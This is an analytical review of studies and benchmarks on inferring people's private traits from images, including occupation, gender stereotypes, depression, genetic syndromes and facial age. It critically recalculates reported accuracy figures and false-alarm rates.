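Invented data suit this kind of comparison because the researchers know every true answer and can change one thing at a time. Invented data also make some results easy to predict. If a profile describes a woman, the image generator will usually draw a woman, and a model can identify her gender from the image. The same problem affects less visible traits, such as occupation. An image generator prompted to show a chef's day may include a white hat and a steel kitchen, which another model will easily recognise, whereas a real chef may mostly post photographs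 unrelated to work, such as pictures of a dog.

PRISM's comparison of models with humans is weaker than its headline figures suggest. Twenty computer-science students averaged 37.1 on a sample of the profiles, and the researchers reported an average of 54.25 for the best model, Gemini. But Gemini's twelve listed scores average 49.2. The reported averages for the other three models are also too high, by about eight points each, and after correction the weakest, GLM, beats the students by two points. The students were allowed to use language models, so their score isn't a purely human baseline.

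MultiPriv, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, tests whether models can link separate records to one person. It contains ten images for each of 40 invented people and covers 36 types of private detail. The images include identity cards, medical reports and vehicle licences. In one task, the model must read a patient's name on a medical report, find the vehicle licence with the same name, and take the address from it. The main linking results cover only 18 of the 50-odd models, and 11 of those scored above 80 percent.

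Most of these links depend on legible text, and the rest mainly on faces or fingerprints. MultiPriv therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can guess a trait from a picture of a kitchen or a holiday. It does show that a model can assemble a file on someone whose documents are mixed in with other people's, and that the model need not be large. The version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters scored 87.1 percent, almost the same as the version with 32 billion.

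GPT-5 scored only 46 percent overall because MultiPriv counts refusals as failures. Sun and colleagues found that the model refused 45 percent of the questions and was right on 91 percent of those it answered.

Data about invented people can't show how often real albums reveal their owners' undisclosed traits. Yan and colleagues found readable text in 82.4 percent of their invented photographs, against a median of 17 percent in the ten volunteers' real albums, so they describe their benchmark as a stress test. In the data of Peng and colleagues, 63.4 percent of the exposed traits require evidence from several posts, but that share results from a language model's decisions about where to put the clues. Their test participants could not reliably tell the invented images from real ones, but realistic images can still contain far more clues than people's pictures usually do.

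### Stated and inferred facts

*PriMobiBench* comes closest to measuring the difference between reading and inferring across a set of images, though it uses phone screenshots rather than photographs. An automated agent carried out everyday tasks in 16 apps, and the researchers inserted details from 50 invented profiles into the screens. A typical task produced about 11 screenshots containing seven to ten private details.

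Five models then built profiles from the screenshots. They recovered 59 to 83 percent of the facts that the screens stated, but only 26 to 59 percent of those they had to infer. GPT-5-mini had the narrowest gap, at 24 percentage points. The larger of the two Qwen2.5-VL models had the widest, at 45, even though it recovered almost as many stated facts as GPT-5-mini.

The scoring is stricter than PAPI's because a model judge marked each answer only as right or wrong. The judge agreed with human reviewers in 98.5 percent of 400 cases. The researchers also tested GPT-5-mini on unaltered screenshots with naturally occurring details. It recovered 72 percent of the profile from these and 70 percent from the altered ones, so the inserted details probably did not make the test much easier.

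Phone screens contain much more text than most photographs, so the percentages won't carry over to a photo album. They still show how much a profile score depends on the mix of questions. GPT-5-mini scored 70 percent overall, but would have scored 83 percent on a test of only stated facts and 59 percent on a test of only inferred facts.

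## How well models guess occupation

Researchers were training software to guess people's jobs from photographs about a decade before anyone could ask a VLM to do it. The early classifiers relied mostly on clothing, so they did best on jobs with distinctive clothes.

### The first classifiers

For *Predicting Occupation via Human Clothing and Contexts* (2011), Song, Wang and colleagues collected more than 5,000 photographs of people in 20 occupations. Their program found the head, torso and shoulders in each picture and described the clothes and haircut. It could also use the surroundings if the picture showed any. It worked only on people roughly facing the camera.

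Shao, Li and Fu (2013), in *What Do You Do?*, extended the idea to groups of people in any pose. Their program first estimated simple features of each person's clothing, such as a helmet, an apron or a striped shirt. It then considered who else was in the picture and where they were. For example, a waiter often stands beside a seated customer, so a person next to a likely customer got a higher score for "waiter". The program labelled the clearest case first and used that label to help classify the others.

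The researchers chose 14 occupations from a list of more than 200, keeping those that people can recognise by sight, mainly from hats and uniforms. They searched the web for the job titles and kept at least 500 pictures of each occupation. They reported average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures. If the classifier ranks every picture of a soldier above all the others, it scores 100 percent for soldiers. A random ranking would score roughly 7 percent.

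The program averaged 41.1 percent, compared with 35.0 percent for the method of Song and colleagues on the same pictures. It scored 75.1 percent on soldiers and 60.5 percent on soccer players, but only 25.1 percent on students and 15.7 percent on teachers. Teachers have no typical way of dressing, and the program labeled them as many other occupations. It also tended to label construction workers as firefighters, presumably because both wear helmets.

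Uniforms don't explain all the scores, though. The program scored only 24.1 percent on police officers but 59.4 percent on lawyers, who Shao and colleagues note were nearly always facing the camera. From the background alone, it scored 31.7 percent on lawyers, higher than on any other job. A web search for "lawyer" probably returns a lot of law-firm portraits, and the program may have learned to recognise those. If so, it would be no use for identifying a lawyer in a photo taken at home.

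A later dataset has a similar problem. In *Predicting Occupation from Images by Combining Face and Body Context Information*, Chu and Chiu (2017) argued that a single picture of a face can be enough to predict someone's job. One of their two datasets has 2,062 pictures of doctors, professors, police officers, athletes and news anchors, taken from the official websites of hospitals, universities, television channels and other organisations in Asia. Portraits on a hospital's website often share a backdrop, lighting and pose. These are possible confounders, which vary with a trait and can be mistaken for a sign of it. A classifier could tell doctors from professors mainly by the style of the portrait.

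Office jobs are hard to guess for the more basic reason that they can look alike. An accountant, a programmer and a personnel manager may all wear the same shirt and sit at the same kind of laptop, so a model can infer little more than "office worker" from a photograph of any of them. Shao and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing visually distinctive jobs, so even their 41.1 percent is for an easier task than guessing the job of a random adult.

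A VLM can use clues that these classifiers ignored, such as a textbook on a desk or program code on a second monitor. However, some clues are text that discloses information about the person's work, such as "Nursing Department" on a lanyard, and a model that reads this text is not inferring an undisclosed trait.

### Two high scores

VLMs have scored far higher on occupation than the early classifiers did, but on different tests. The two best-known results come from the Reddit dataset VIP and from PAPI, for which volunteers chose sets of ten photographs.

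| Test | Evidence for each guess | Cases | What earned credit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tömekçe and colleagues, GPT4-V | One posted photograph | 31 labels | The same job or nearly the same | 77.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, Claude with one prompt | Ten chosen photographs | 251 people in 31 occupations | Similarity, in five steps | 81.0 out of 100 |
| Liu and colleagues, HolmesEye with Claude | Ten chosen photographs | 251 people in 31 occupations | Similarity, in five steps | 94.3 out of 100 |

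On VIP, 77.4 percent means 24 right answers out of 31. With so few labels, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 60 to 89 percent. CogAgent-VQA, the best open model, got 22 right (71.0 percent), only two fewer.

The labels were also fairly easy, with the labellers placing 25 of the 31 in the lowest two of five difficulty levels. The scoring allowed near misses, such as "electronics engineer" for "electrical engineer". Only about one image in nine in VIP has an occupation label. The result is good evidence that GPT4-V could usually name a job that a careful person could also identify, but it provides little evidence about the unlabelled images.

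Liu and colleagues recruited about eight volunteers from each of 31 occupations. Inexact answers could earn up to 0.75 credit, so Claude's score of 81.0 means it was exactly right for between 24 percent of people, if every inexact answer earned the maximum, and 81 percent, if every inexact answer earned nothing. The same calculation gives a range of 77 to 94 percent for the full system, HolmesEye, so it must have got most of the jobs exactly right.

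HolmesEye's comparison of photographs in groups of three was especially useful for guessing occupation. Without this stage, the score fell from 94.3 to 79.6, slightly below the single prompt's score. No other stage made as much difference to any trait. This makes sense if a workplace or work clothes appear in several of a person's pictures, although volunteers choosing pictures to hint at their jobs would have made such repetition more likely.

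### Guessing from everyday videos

Occupations were much harder to guess from the everyday videos in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, which were not selected for the clues they contained. Each contributor could submit up to 20 videos, and the researchers kept 508 from 58 people. Software detected a person in about four-fifths of the videos, and half of the videos were shorter than 26 seconds.

Contributors reported their own jobs. The models had to choose from 22 occupations (the paper lists only 21), including student, teacher, designer, healthcare professional and government employee, or answer "unknown". A random choice among the 22 would be right about 4.5 percent of the time. Some models received whole videos, some 15 frames together, and some single frames, which is closest to guessing from a photograph.

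The researchers also recruited 60 people as judges, mostly in their early twenties with a bachelor's degree. Each watched ten videos with no time limit. They could also answer "unknown", but they never did for occupation, which they guessed correctly 29.9 percent of the time.

The paper's text gives a far higher figure for the best model, GPT-4o mini, which reached 76.86 percent accuracy from single frames, "more than doubling human performance". But the model answered "unknown" in 96.5 percent of cases. Getting 76.86 percent of the remaining 3.5 percent right amounts to 2.7 percent of all cases.

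Even the 76.86 percent figure isn't in the paper's results table, which gives GPT-4o mini 45.0 percent on single frames, with an abstention rate of 84.7 percent. The higher figure may come from choosing the most revealing frame, since the text elsewhere refers to a "single best frame", or it may come from an earlier version of the results. The table also omits the text's best figure for age, 88.42 percent.

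### Counting the unanswered cases

As with the other traits, the table's accuracy for occupation covers only the cases a model answered. The paper doesn't state this clearly, but GPT-4o mini answered only 15.3 percent of the single-frame cases, so it could not have scored 45.0 percent if unanswered cases counted as wrong.

Multiplying a model's accuracy by the share of cases it answered gives the share of all cases in which it named the right job.

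| Guesser | Material | Cases answered | Right when answered | Right over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Plus | Whole video | 91.7% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| **Human judges** | **Whole video** | **100%** | **29.9%** | **29.9%** |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 frames | 43.2% | 68.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 15 frames | 84.6% | 31.9% | 26.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | Whole video | 75.5% | 35.1% | 26.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Whole video | 74.4% | 31.0% | 23.1% |
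| Qwen-VL-Max | Single frame | 70.0% | 26.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whole video | 69.6% | 21.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15 frames | 30.0% | 48.3% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Whole video | 30.4% | 46.4% | 14.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Single frame | 26.1% | 39.9% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | Single frame | 15.3% | 45.0% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Single frame | 14.6% | 38.3% | 5.6% |

(This leaves out Qwen2-VL-72B on 15 frames. The paper gives it the same abstention rates as Qwen2.5-VL-72B on whole videos, to two decimals, for all seven traits, so one set is probably a copying error.)

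Only Qwen-VL-Plus identified the right job more often than the human judges, and by only two percentage points. The best model was right in 18.6 percent of cases when given single frames, which is well above chance but well below the accuracy of the judges, who saw whole videos.

The paper's claim that VLMs have "superhuman" ability therefore doesn't hold for occupation, although the paper does report the abstention rates and state that no model was both accurate and reliable.

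It is useful for a model to name a job only when it is likely to be right, so ranking the models by the last column alone would also be unfair. Gemini with 15 frames was right on 68.3 percent of the jobs it named, and its stated confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. A company that wants a list of likely teachers can discard the people whose jobs the model didn't name. The human judges probably couldn't have matched this by skipping their least confident answers, because their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.09). Some models tended to be more confident when they were wrong, as Qwen2.5-VL-72B was in one condition.

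Gemini's result may also rest on few cases. The paper doesn't report how many videos Gemini received, but the smallest whole numbers that fit both of Gemini's percentages are 28 right answers out of 41, from 95 videos. If these are the actual counts, the 95 percent interval for Gemini's accuracy over all cases would run from about 21 to 39 percent, too wide to show whether it was better or worse than the judges.

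The human baseline also has problems. Sixty people each judged ten videos, for a total of 600 judgements. The paper reports six judgements per video, so the judges covered only about 100 of the 508 videos. Their individual scores on occupation reportedly ranged from 6.67 to 61.11 percent, but someone who judges ten videos can only score a multiple of ten percent. The judges also agreed with one another hardly more than they would by chance.

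The paper also doesn't report what share of the videos came from people in the most common occupation, so the scores can't be compared with the score from always guessing that occupation. The videos aren't independent either, because one contributor's 20 videos all have the same correct answer. A model can therefore raise its score a lot by correctly identifying one prolific contributor as a student. For judging how well the results would carry over to other people, the effective sample size is closer to the 58 contributors than to the 508 videos.

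### More frames and longer prompts

Qwen-VL-Max is the only model in the table tested on all three kinds of material. Its accuracy over all cases rose from 18.6 percent with single frames to 26.9 percent with 15 frames, but was no higher with the whole video (26.5 percent).

The researchers nevertheless conclude that guessing an occupation depends on the order of events. When they shuffled the videos' frames, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy on occupation fell from 42.9 to 39.1 percent, a drop the paper doesn't mark as statistically significant. In one of the paper's examples, a model guessed that a video's maker was an engineer because the video toured a shopping mall's air-conditioning systems. The model also cited the video's "stated purpose", which was to "deepen professional understanding", so part of its answer came from a disclosure rather than the order of the shots.

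Prompts seemed to matter more than the order of frames. Asking a model to reason step by step raised its accuracy on occupation from 32.5 to 42.9 percent, and also giving it the role of a privacy expert raised it to 44.8 percent. But the paper doesn't report abstention rates for this comparison. If the longer prompt made the model answer only the easier cases, its accuracy would rise even though it named no more jobs correctly. It is also unclear which model was tested, because the paper labels the results as GPT-4o's but one row is identical to Qwen-VL-Max's scores on whole videos.

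### Objects that models cite

One prompt in *The Pervasive Blind Spot* includes a sample answer to show the models what to produce. The answer is about a street scene at the Spring Festival, the Chinese new year holiday, and gives the maker's occupation as "student". It bases 40 percent of this guess on festive lanterns, 30 percent on a cartoon sculpture, 20 percent on the video player's controls and 10 percent on a smartphone. The longer version includes the reasoning that students have free time during the festival, although most people in China do too because it is a national holiday.

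The sample answer also uses its earlier guess that the person was between 18 and 25 as evidence for "student". That guess is based partly on the same lanterns and sculpture, so a mistake about age would carry over to occupation. The overlap would also make the explanation seem to have more independent evidence than it does.

The models' explanations for their occupation guesses poorly matched the results of the researchers' blurring test, which hid every object of one kind, such as all the books. The correlation between the credit that models gave to objects and the effect of blurring them was only 0.35, so the stated credit accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in the measured effect. For sex, the correlation was 0.71. Models often cited televisions, laptops, phones and books when guessing a job, but blurring people had the clearest effect, lowering accuracy by 7.2 percentage points.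 Accuracy was also about 25 points higher in videos that showed people most of the time than in those that rarely showed anyone.

This test may exaggerate how unreliable the explanations are. The models had to choose from a fixed list of common objects, so they could not cite an atmosphere or a style of filming even if it had influenced the guess. Also, if a stethoscope and a white coat both suggest a doctor, blurring only one may not change the guess, even though the model used both. Still, someone who wants to hide their job can't rely on a model's explanation to decide what to remove from a picture.

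### Occupational stereotypes

When a picture doesn't make someone's occupation clear, a model may rely on who usually does which job. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *DSO*, measured this in five open VLMs by showing them pairs of images of a man and a woman and asking questions such as "Who is the doctor?" Only one person was a doctor in some pairs, but when both were, an unbiased model would pick the man and the woman equally often.

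For each occupation, the researchers took the share of answers that matched the gender stereotype and subtracted the share that went against it. If a model chose the stereotyped person 65 percent of the time and the other person 35 percent, the gap would be 30 percentage points. They then averaged the absolute values of these gaps across occupations, so that a preference for male nurses could not cancel out a preference for male doctors.

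All five models had an average gap of 26 to 33 points. They were right 92 to 97 percent of the time when the two people had different jobs, so they could recognise the occupations well, and gender mattered mainly when the other evidence was balanced. Taking the direction of each gap into account, the models leaned towards the stereotype by 17 to 22 points. This is smaller than the average gap, so the models evidently leaned the other way for some occupations.

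The models were choosing between two people who both had the job, so these figures aren't error rates for naming a stranger's job from an ordinary photograph. But a stereotype can influence the answer most when a photograph leaves the job uncertain, and such photographs are common, as the abstention rates above suggest.

A model can score higher on accuracy by stereotyping. Suppose 100 people at an invented hospital wear identical scrubs: 40 female nurses, 10 female doctors, 20 male nurses and 30 male doctors. A model that always answers "nurse" is right about 60 of them. A model that calls every woman a nurse and every man a doctor is right about 70, but wrong about every female doctor and every male nurse. An overall score, such as 77.4 percent on VIP, doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated among particular people in this way.

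People also rely on assumptions. The human judges in *The Pervasive Blind Spot* chose marketing or sales for 16.1 percent of the videos, although the true share was 1.8 percent. They chose "freelancer" for 9.8 percent, although there were no freelancers. The researchers suspect that social stereotypes influenced these guesses, but "freelancer" may also have been an easy answer for anyone filmed outdoors on a weekday.

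Instructions to avoid bias made little difference in four of the five models that Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested, and increased the average gap from 30.2 to 39.2 points in Llama 3.2 11B. Small changes to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an image and a question, worked better. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a weak version of this correction reduced the gap from 25.8 to 15.4 points and hardly affected accuracy on the pairs with different jobs. The full-strength version reduced the gap to 8.7 points but lowered accuracy on those pairs from 96.5 to 80.0 percent.

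## How photographs reveal or suggest health conditions

Illness rarely shows in clothing the way a soldier's job does, but a photograph can still suggest an illness if it shows a medicine, a mobility aid or a clinic. The subjects and colours of people's photographs may also change with their mental health. Some conditions are visible in the face or body. Different researchers have studied these signs with very different data, so a good result for one is little reason to expect good results for the others.

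### Medicines, aids and waiting rooms

A wheelchair or a leg in plaster is visible, so a model only has to recognise it. Inferring the underlying condition is harder, because a person might use a wheelchair because of a spinal injury or multiple sclerosis, or for two weeks after an operation. An injection pen on a kitchen counter is a weaker sign of diabetes than it used to be, because many people now inject semaglutide from similar pens to lose weight. A picture of a cancer clinic's waiting room could come from a patient, a patient's daughter or someone who works there.

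A model can infer very little from the absence of such objects, because most people keep their medicines in a cupboard and high blood pressure usually has no visible signs.

Tömekçe and colleagues did not score health traits in their Reddit test, so the evidence on general models comes mainly from PAPI and PRISM. PAPI consists of sets of ten photographs that volunteers chose, and PRISM is a collection of invented social-media users. Liu and colleagues classify three of PAPI's twelve traits as health traits.

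| Trait | GPT-4o, one prompt | GPT-4o in HolmesEye | Claude, one prompt | Claude in HolmesEye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health status | 78.4 | 88.3 | 81.1 | 87.8 |
| Hygiene habits | 79.4 | 87.5 | 82.7 | 93.7 |
| Daily routine | 76.5 | 84.5 | 77.9 | 87.9 |

The volunteers rated themselves on these traits, and Liu and colleagues report no medical examination or check of anyone's records, so the ratings are not diagnoses. A woman with well-controlled epilepsy might reasonably rate her health as good. A model that predicted "good" from her hiking pictures would be scored as correct without detecting the epilepsy. Hygiene and daily routine are even less medical, though an insurer might be interested in both.

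The scores also measure how close each guess is on a scale. Always guessing the middle level could score about 80, so Claude may have reached 81.1 with almost no information from the photographs. HolmesEye's 87.8 is better and would correspond to an average error of about half a level on a five-level scale, but it shows only that the system can roughly match how healthy people say they are.

Human participants averaged 78.9 across the three traits. With a single prompt, GPT-4o averaged 78.1 and Claude 80.6, so neither was clearly better or worse than people. Most long-term illnesses cannot be observed directly in images the way a broken leg can, although Liu and colleagues write that health status usually can be.

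PRISM's results for health are lower, though its scoring differs too much for a direct comparison. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, two AI judges rated each guess from 0 to 100. Adding images to the text raised Gemini's score for health status from 38.75 to 50.67, but GPT-4o's only from 37.55 to 38.21. The average across all six models rose from 35.0 to 42.9, a much smaller gain than for sex or age.

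On the sample of profiles that people also judged, the human participants and Gemini both scored 50.0 on health. Qwen scored 53.5, while Doubao and GLM scored lower than the humans, so the models had no general advantage on this trait. The people in the profiles are invented, so a picture held a clue to someone's health only if the software had put it there.

### Depression and Instagram

The best-known study of photographic habits, *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression* (Reece and Danforth, 2017), examined 43,950 photographs posted by 166 Instagram users, 71 of whom had been depressed at some point. The researchers recruited them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The depressed group also had to score at least 22 on a standard questionnaire about symptoms. The paper originally stated this rule backwards, and a 2017 erratum corrected it.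 Of the 509 people who began the survey, 221 refused to share their Instagram data, so the sample probably under-represents people who are careful about privacy.

A program calculated the average hue, vividness and brightness of each photograph, counted the faces in it, and recorded whether the user had applied an Instagram filter. It also counted likes, comments and posts per day, so the study doesn't isolate what the photographs alone reveal.

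Reece and Danforth combined everything a person posted on one day into a single observation, called a user-day, for a total of 24,713. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to label each user-day as coming from a depressed or a healthy person.

The depressed participants' photographs tended to be bluer, greyer and darker, and they attracted more comments but fewer likes. The photographs were more likely to include a face, but had fewer faces on average. Depressed participants used filters less often. When they did, they disproportionately chose Inkwell, which turns a picture black and white, while healthy participants favoured Valencia, which lightens it.

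Other Mechanical Turk workers rated 13,184 of the photographs for how happy, sad, likable and interesting they seemed. The happiness and sadness ratings helped predict depression but were almost unrelated to how blue, dark or grey a picture was, so the workers and the program were evidently responding to different features of the photographs.

Reece and Danforth trained a second classifier that used only what the depressed participants had posted before their first diagnosis. People who know they have depression may choose pictures to express it, and the first classifier might be detecting that choice. They compared both classifiers with general practitioners, using an earlier analysis of 118 studies of how well these doctors recognise depression without questionnaires.

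| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of positive answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, all posts | 69.7% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| Classifier, posts before diagnosis | 31.8% | 83.3% | 54.1% |
| General practitioners | 51.0% | 81.3% | 42% |

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. For the classifiers, both figures refer to user-days instead of people. (The paper's text gives the doctors' sensitivity as 42 percent, but its table gives 51.0 and lists 42 percent as the share of their positive answers that were right.)

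A specificity of 47.8 percent means that the first classifier flagged more than half of the healthy participants' days. The paper scales its results to 100 user-days, giving 37 correct alarms, 17 misses and 23 false alarms, which it calls "a relatively low number". The classifier labeled the remaining 23 healthy days correctly, so it was right about 60 of the 100 days, compared with 54 if it had labeled every day "depressed".

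The second classifier flagged far fewer healthy days, but missed two-thirds of the depressed ones. Judging from its published scores, about 38 percent of its user-days came from depressed people, so always answering "healthy" would have been right on about 62 percent of days. The classifier was right on about 64 percent. Reece and Danforth argue that this result understates what the method can do, because the classifier had less data to learn from.

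### Whether the classifier beat the doctors

Reece and Danforth conclude that their model improved considerably on unassisted doctors, mainly because most of its positive answers were right, while most of the doctors' were wrong. But the share of positive answers that are right depends heavily on how common depression is in the sample. More than half of the user-days the model classified came from depressed people, whereas 21.9 percent of the doctors' patients were depressed.

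If 21.9 percent of the user-days had come from depressed people, about 27 percent of the first classifier's positive results and 35 percent of the second's would have been correct, compared with 42 percent of the doctors'. The doctors also did much better than the first classifier on specificity and much better than the second on sensitivity. The claim that Instagram photographs reveal depression better than a visit to the doctor is therefore wrong on the study's own numbers. The paper does describe the comparison as informal and notes in a footnote that it isn't statistically robust.

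Another problem is that the classifiers were trained on a random 70 percent of the observations and tested on the rest, so days from the same person could end up in both sets. A classifier could then do well partly by recognising someone's favourite filter or usual number of likes, which would not help it with people who weren't in the training data.

Guntuku, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2019), in *What Twitter Profile and Posted Images Reveal About Depression and Anxiety*, object to treating each day of a person's posts as a separate observation, since the questionnaire measured each person's depression only once. They treated each person as one observation instead. Of 887 American Twitter users who filled in questionnaires about depression and anxiety, 560 had posted at least 20 images each, 145,436 in total. The researchers kept anyone in the training data out of the test data, and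 analysed the images' aesthetics and content as well as their colour.

The best model's predictions of depression had a correlation of only 0.167 with the questionnaire scores, so they accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in those scores. No individual image feature had a statistically significant link to mental health after correction for the number of comparisons.

The same paper also reports a much higher correlation, 0.619, between the image model's predictions and depression estimates that a language model had made from users' tweets. These users were a larger group who had never answered a depression questionnaire. When Guntuku and colleagues compared the language model's estimates with real questionnaire scores on Twitter, the correlation was 0.12. The 0.619 is therefore mainly evidence that people's pictures and words are correlated.

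In that larger group, users whose tweets suggested depression posted more greyscale, dim and washed-out images, which fits the Instagram findings. They also posted more pictures of animals and text, and fewer of sport, meals and beaches. These patterns may well be real on average, but they are much too weak to show whether a particular person is depressed.

*Social Media for Mental Health* (2025), a review, still makes the stronger claim that depressed users' photographs are easy to distinguish from those of healthy users. It describes work in which depressed users posted greyer and darker images, but it also reports higher hue values for healthy users, the opposite of what Reece and Danforth found. The wider field has similar weaknesses. According to Northeastern Global News' *Key biases in AI models used for detecting depression on social media*, another review found that roughly 17 percent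 of studies had not properly divided their data for training and testing. Many also relied on overall accuracy even though far more of their users were healthy than depressed.

### Counting the false alarms among 10,000 people

Suppose a company ran the Instagram classifiers on 10,000 ordinary adults, and the classifiers worked as well on new people as they did on user-days, which is a generous assumption. *Fusing Visual, Textual and Connectivity Clues for Studying Mental Health* (2019) states that depression affects 6.7 percent of Americans each year, so about 670 of the adults would have it and 9,330 would not.

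The first classifier would flag 467 (69.7 percent) of the 670 people with depression and miss the other 203. It would also flag 4,870 (52.2 percent) of the 9,330 people without depression. Fewer than one in eleven of the 5,337 people flagged would have depression.

The table repeats the calculation for a condition that affects one person in a thousand, or 10 of the 10,000.

| Condition and classifier | True alarms | False alarms | Missed | Share of alarms that are true |
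|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, all posts | 467 | 4,870 | 203 | 8.7% |
| Depression, posts before diagnosis | 213 | 1,558 | 457 | 12.0% |
| Rare condition, same scores as all posts | 7 | 5,215 | 3 | 0.13% |
| Rare condition, same scores as before diagnosis | 3 | 1,668 | 7 | 0.19% |

A person on the first classifier's list has an 8.7 percent chance of having depression, up from 6.7 percent, so the classifier is only slightly informative. For the rare condition, the list would contain about 750 people for every one who had it. Even a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 99 percent would find all or nearly all of the 10 people with the condition but falsely flag about 100 others.

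A doctor can follow up a weak result with an interview or a blood test. Someone compiling a marketing list or screening job applicants probably won't, so false positives would go uncorrected.

### Genetic syndromes in the face

Some rare conditions change the face in recognisable ways. Doctors who specialise in genetic syndromes have long used features such as the spacing of the eyes or the shape of the mouth as clues, but there are hundreds of syndromes, and a doctor may never have seen most of them.

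In *DeepGestalt*, Gurovich, Hanani and colleagues (2018) describe software that suggests which syndromes a person may have from a photograph of their face. It comes from FDNA, a Boston company that employed several of them. The program finds the face, marks 130 points on it, and uses them to straighten it. It then crops the whole face and several parts, such as the eyes and the lower half, and shrinks each crop to 100 by 100 pixels in greyscale. A separate neural network examines each crop and gives every syndrome a score. The program averages each syndrome's scores and returns a ranked list of syndromes.

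Training was difficult because the syndromes are rare. The researchers first trained the networks to tell 10,575 people apart in nearly half a million ordinary face pictures. They then retrained the networks on 26,190 images of patients with 216 syndromes, so that the networks could adapt what they had learned about faces.

In a test on 502 images of patients with 92 syndromes, the program ranked the correct syndrome first for 60.0 percent of images and in its top ten for 91.0 percent. When the researchers shuffled the correct answers at random, those figures fell to 3.0 and 17.8 percent, so the program had learned to recognise many of the syndromes. The whole-face network alone ranked the correct syndrome in its top five for 77.5 percent of images, and adding the networks for parts of the face raised this to 83.7 percent.

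Everyone in the test that produced the 91 percent figure had a diagnosis of one of the syndromes on the program's list, so the program only had to identify which syndrome a person had, not decide whether they had one. A program that ranks 216 syndromes puts one of them first even when the face is healthy. Because the test included no healthy people, it did not measure specificity for them, and nobody could use the 91 percent to calculate the rate of false alarms among strangers.

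Two smaller experiments tested whether a narrower version of the program could tell if patients had a particular syndrome. For Cornelia de Lange syndrome, it was right on 31 of 32 photographs, or 96.9 percent, while 65 specialists had averaged 75 percent on the same pictures in an earlier study. Since 23 of the 32 showed people with the syndrome, always answering "yes" would have scored 72 percent. For Angelman syndrome, the program recognised 8 of 10 patients and correctly ruled out the syndrome in all 15 other people. Twenty specialists had, on average, recognised 60 percent of people with the syndrome and correctly ruled it out in 78 percent of those without it.

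The program raised no false alarms among the 15 people without Angelman syndrome. This is encouraging, but with so few people the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 18 percent. Those 15 people had other genetic syndromes, so they don't represent the general public. Angelman syndrome affects roughly one person in 15,000. If the program wrongly flagged even 1 percent of people, a search of 10,000 holidaymakers would produce about 100 false alarms and probably no real cases.

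The ranking is useful in a clinic because a doctor already suspects a syndrome and can order a genetic test to check. Later systems combine photographs with other evidence, such as clinical text in the system described by *GestaltMML* (2023). *GestaltMML* calls DeepGestalt's network design relatively dated and cites many studies of how age, sex and ethnicity affect the signs and frequency of these disorders. A program trained on few patients of a certain background may therefore do worse on that group.

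### Face age and cancer survival

FaceAge, a neural network, estimates a person's age from a photograph of the face rather than looking for a particular disease. The theory is that someone who looks older than they are may also have a body that has aged faster. The hospital group Mass General Brigham announced FaceAge in 2025. According to the review *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age*, researchers trained it on 58,851 people they presumed healthy and tested it on 4,906 patients with cancer.

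*Skin aging* reports that the patients looked 4.79 years older than they were, on average. Those who looked older tended to die sooner. The ASCO Post, a cancer newspaper, adds that this link held after the researchers accounted for cancer type, sex and actual age, and was especially strong in patients who looked older than 85. According to Mass General Brigham, FaceAge also predicted the short-term life expectancy of patients receiving palliative radiotherapy better than clinicians did.

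A second study, in 2026, measured how quickly FaceAge rose during treatment. It used two photographs of each of 2,279 patients with cancer, taken at different times, according to Mass General Brigham. Patients whose faces appeared to age faster had a lower chance of survival. Because this method compares each person with their own earlier photograph, someone who has always looked old for their age does not stand out for that reason.

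Both studies are about prognosis in people who already knew they had cancer. Harvard Gazette's *Predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* (2026) also mentions that the technology could improve screening, but finding cancer in people without a diagnosis is much harder than predicting outcomes for patients. *Skin aging* gives an average error of about four years for DEX, another age-estimation model, on carefully selected pictures. That is nearly as large as the average gap between the patients' apparent and real ages.

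By a rough calculation, screening that flags everyone who looks at least five years older than they are would catch about 48 percent of patients and wrongly flag about 16 percent of healthy people. This assumes that healthy people look their age on average, that patients look 4.79 years older on average, and that individual estimates in both groups vary as much as a four-year average error implies. Since few people in a crowd have undiagnosed cancer, nearly all of the alarms would be false.

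Looking old also has many causes besides cancer. *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy*, which used a face-age model to study lung-cancer patients, did not account for sun exposure or cosmetic procedures. The model was suited mainly to people aged 60 or over. Most of the patients were White, and all were treated in one American state.

The source of the photographs can affect how well a classifier appears to detect illness. In the pilot study *Identification of the Facial Features of Patients With Cancer*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2020) collected pictures of cancer patients and took their comparison group from MegaAge, a public collection of faces. They matched the groups by age and sex and removed the backgrounds. But differences in cameras, lighting and image compression could remain, and a classifier could use them to tell the two collections apart without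 learning anything about cancer.

### From clinical portraits to holiday snapshots

The photographs in the syndrome test were less uniform than passport pictures because doctors around the world had uploaded them. Gurovich and colleagues still excluded low-resolution images and any in which their software found no face looking towards the camera. The cancer studies used photographs taken during patients' care.

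Sunglasses, laughter, harsh shadows and beauty filters are probably bigger obstacles to using such programs on holiday pictures than resolution, since a recent phone can capture several faces in a group at 100 by 100 pixels each. *PhotoAgeClock* lists blur, partly hidden faces, strong expressions and head movement among the problems of everyday images. It cites a program that, on such images, chose the correct one of eight age groups 59.9 percent of the time and came within one group 90.6 percent of the time. That may be accurate enough for choosing an advertisement, but a method that depends on a difference of five years needs much more precision.

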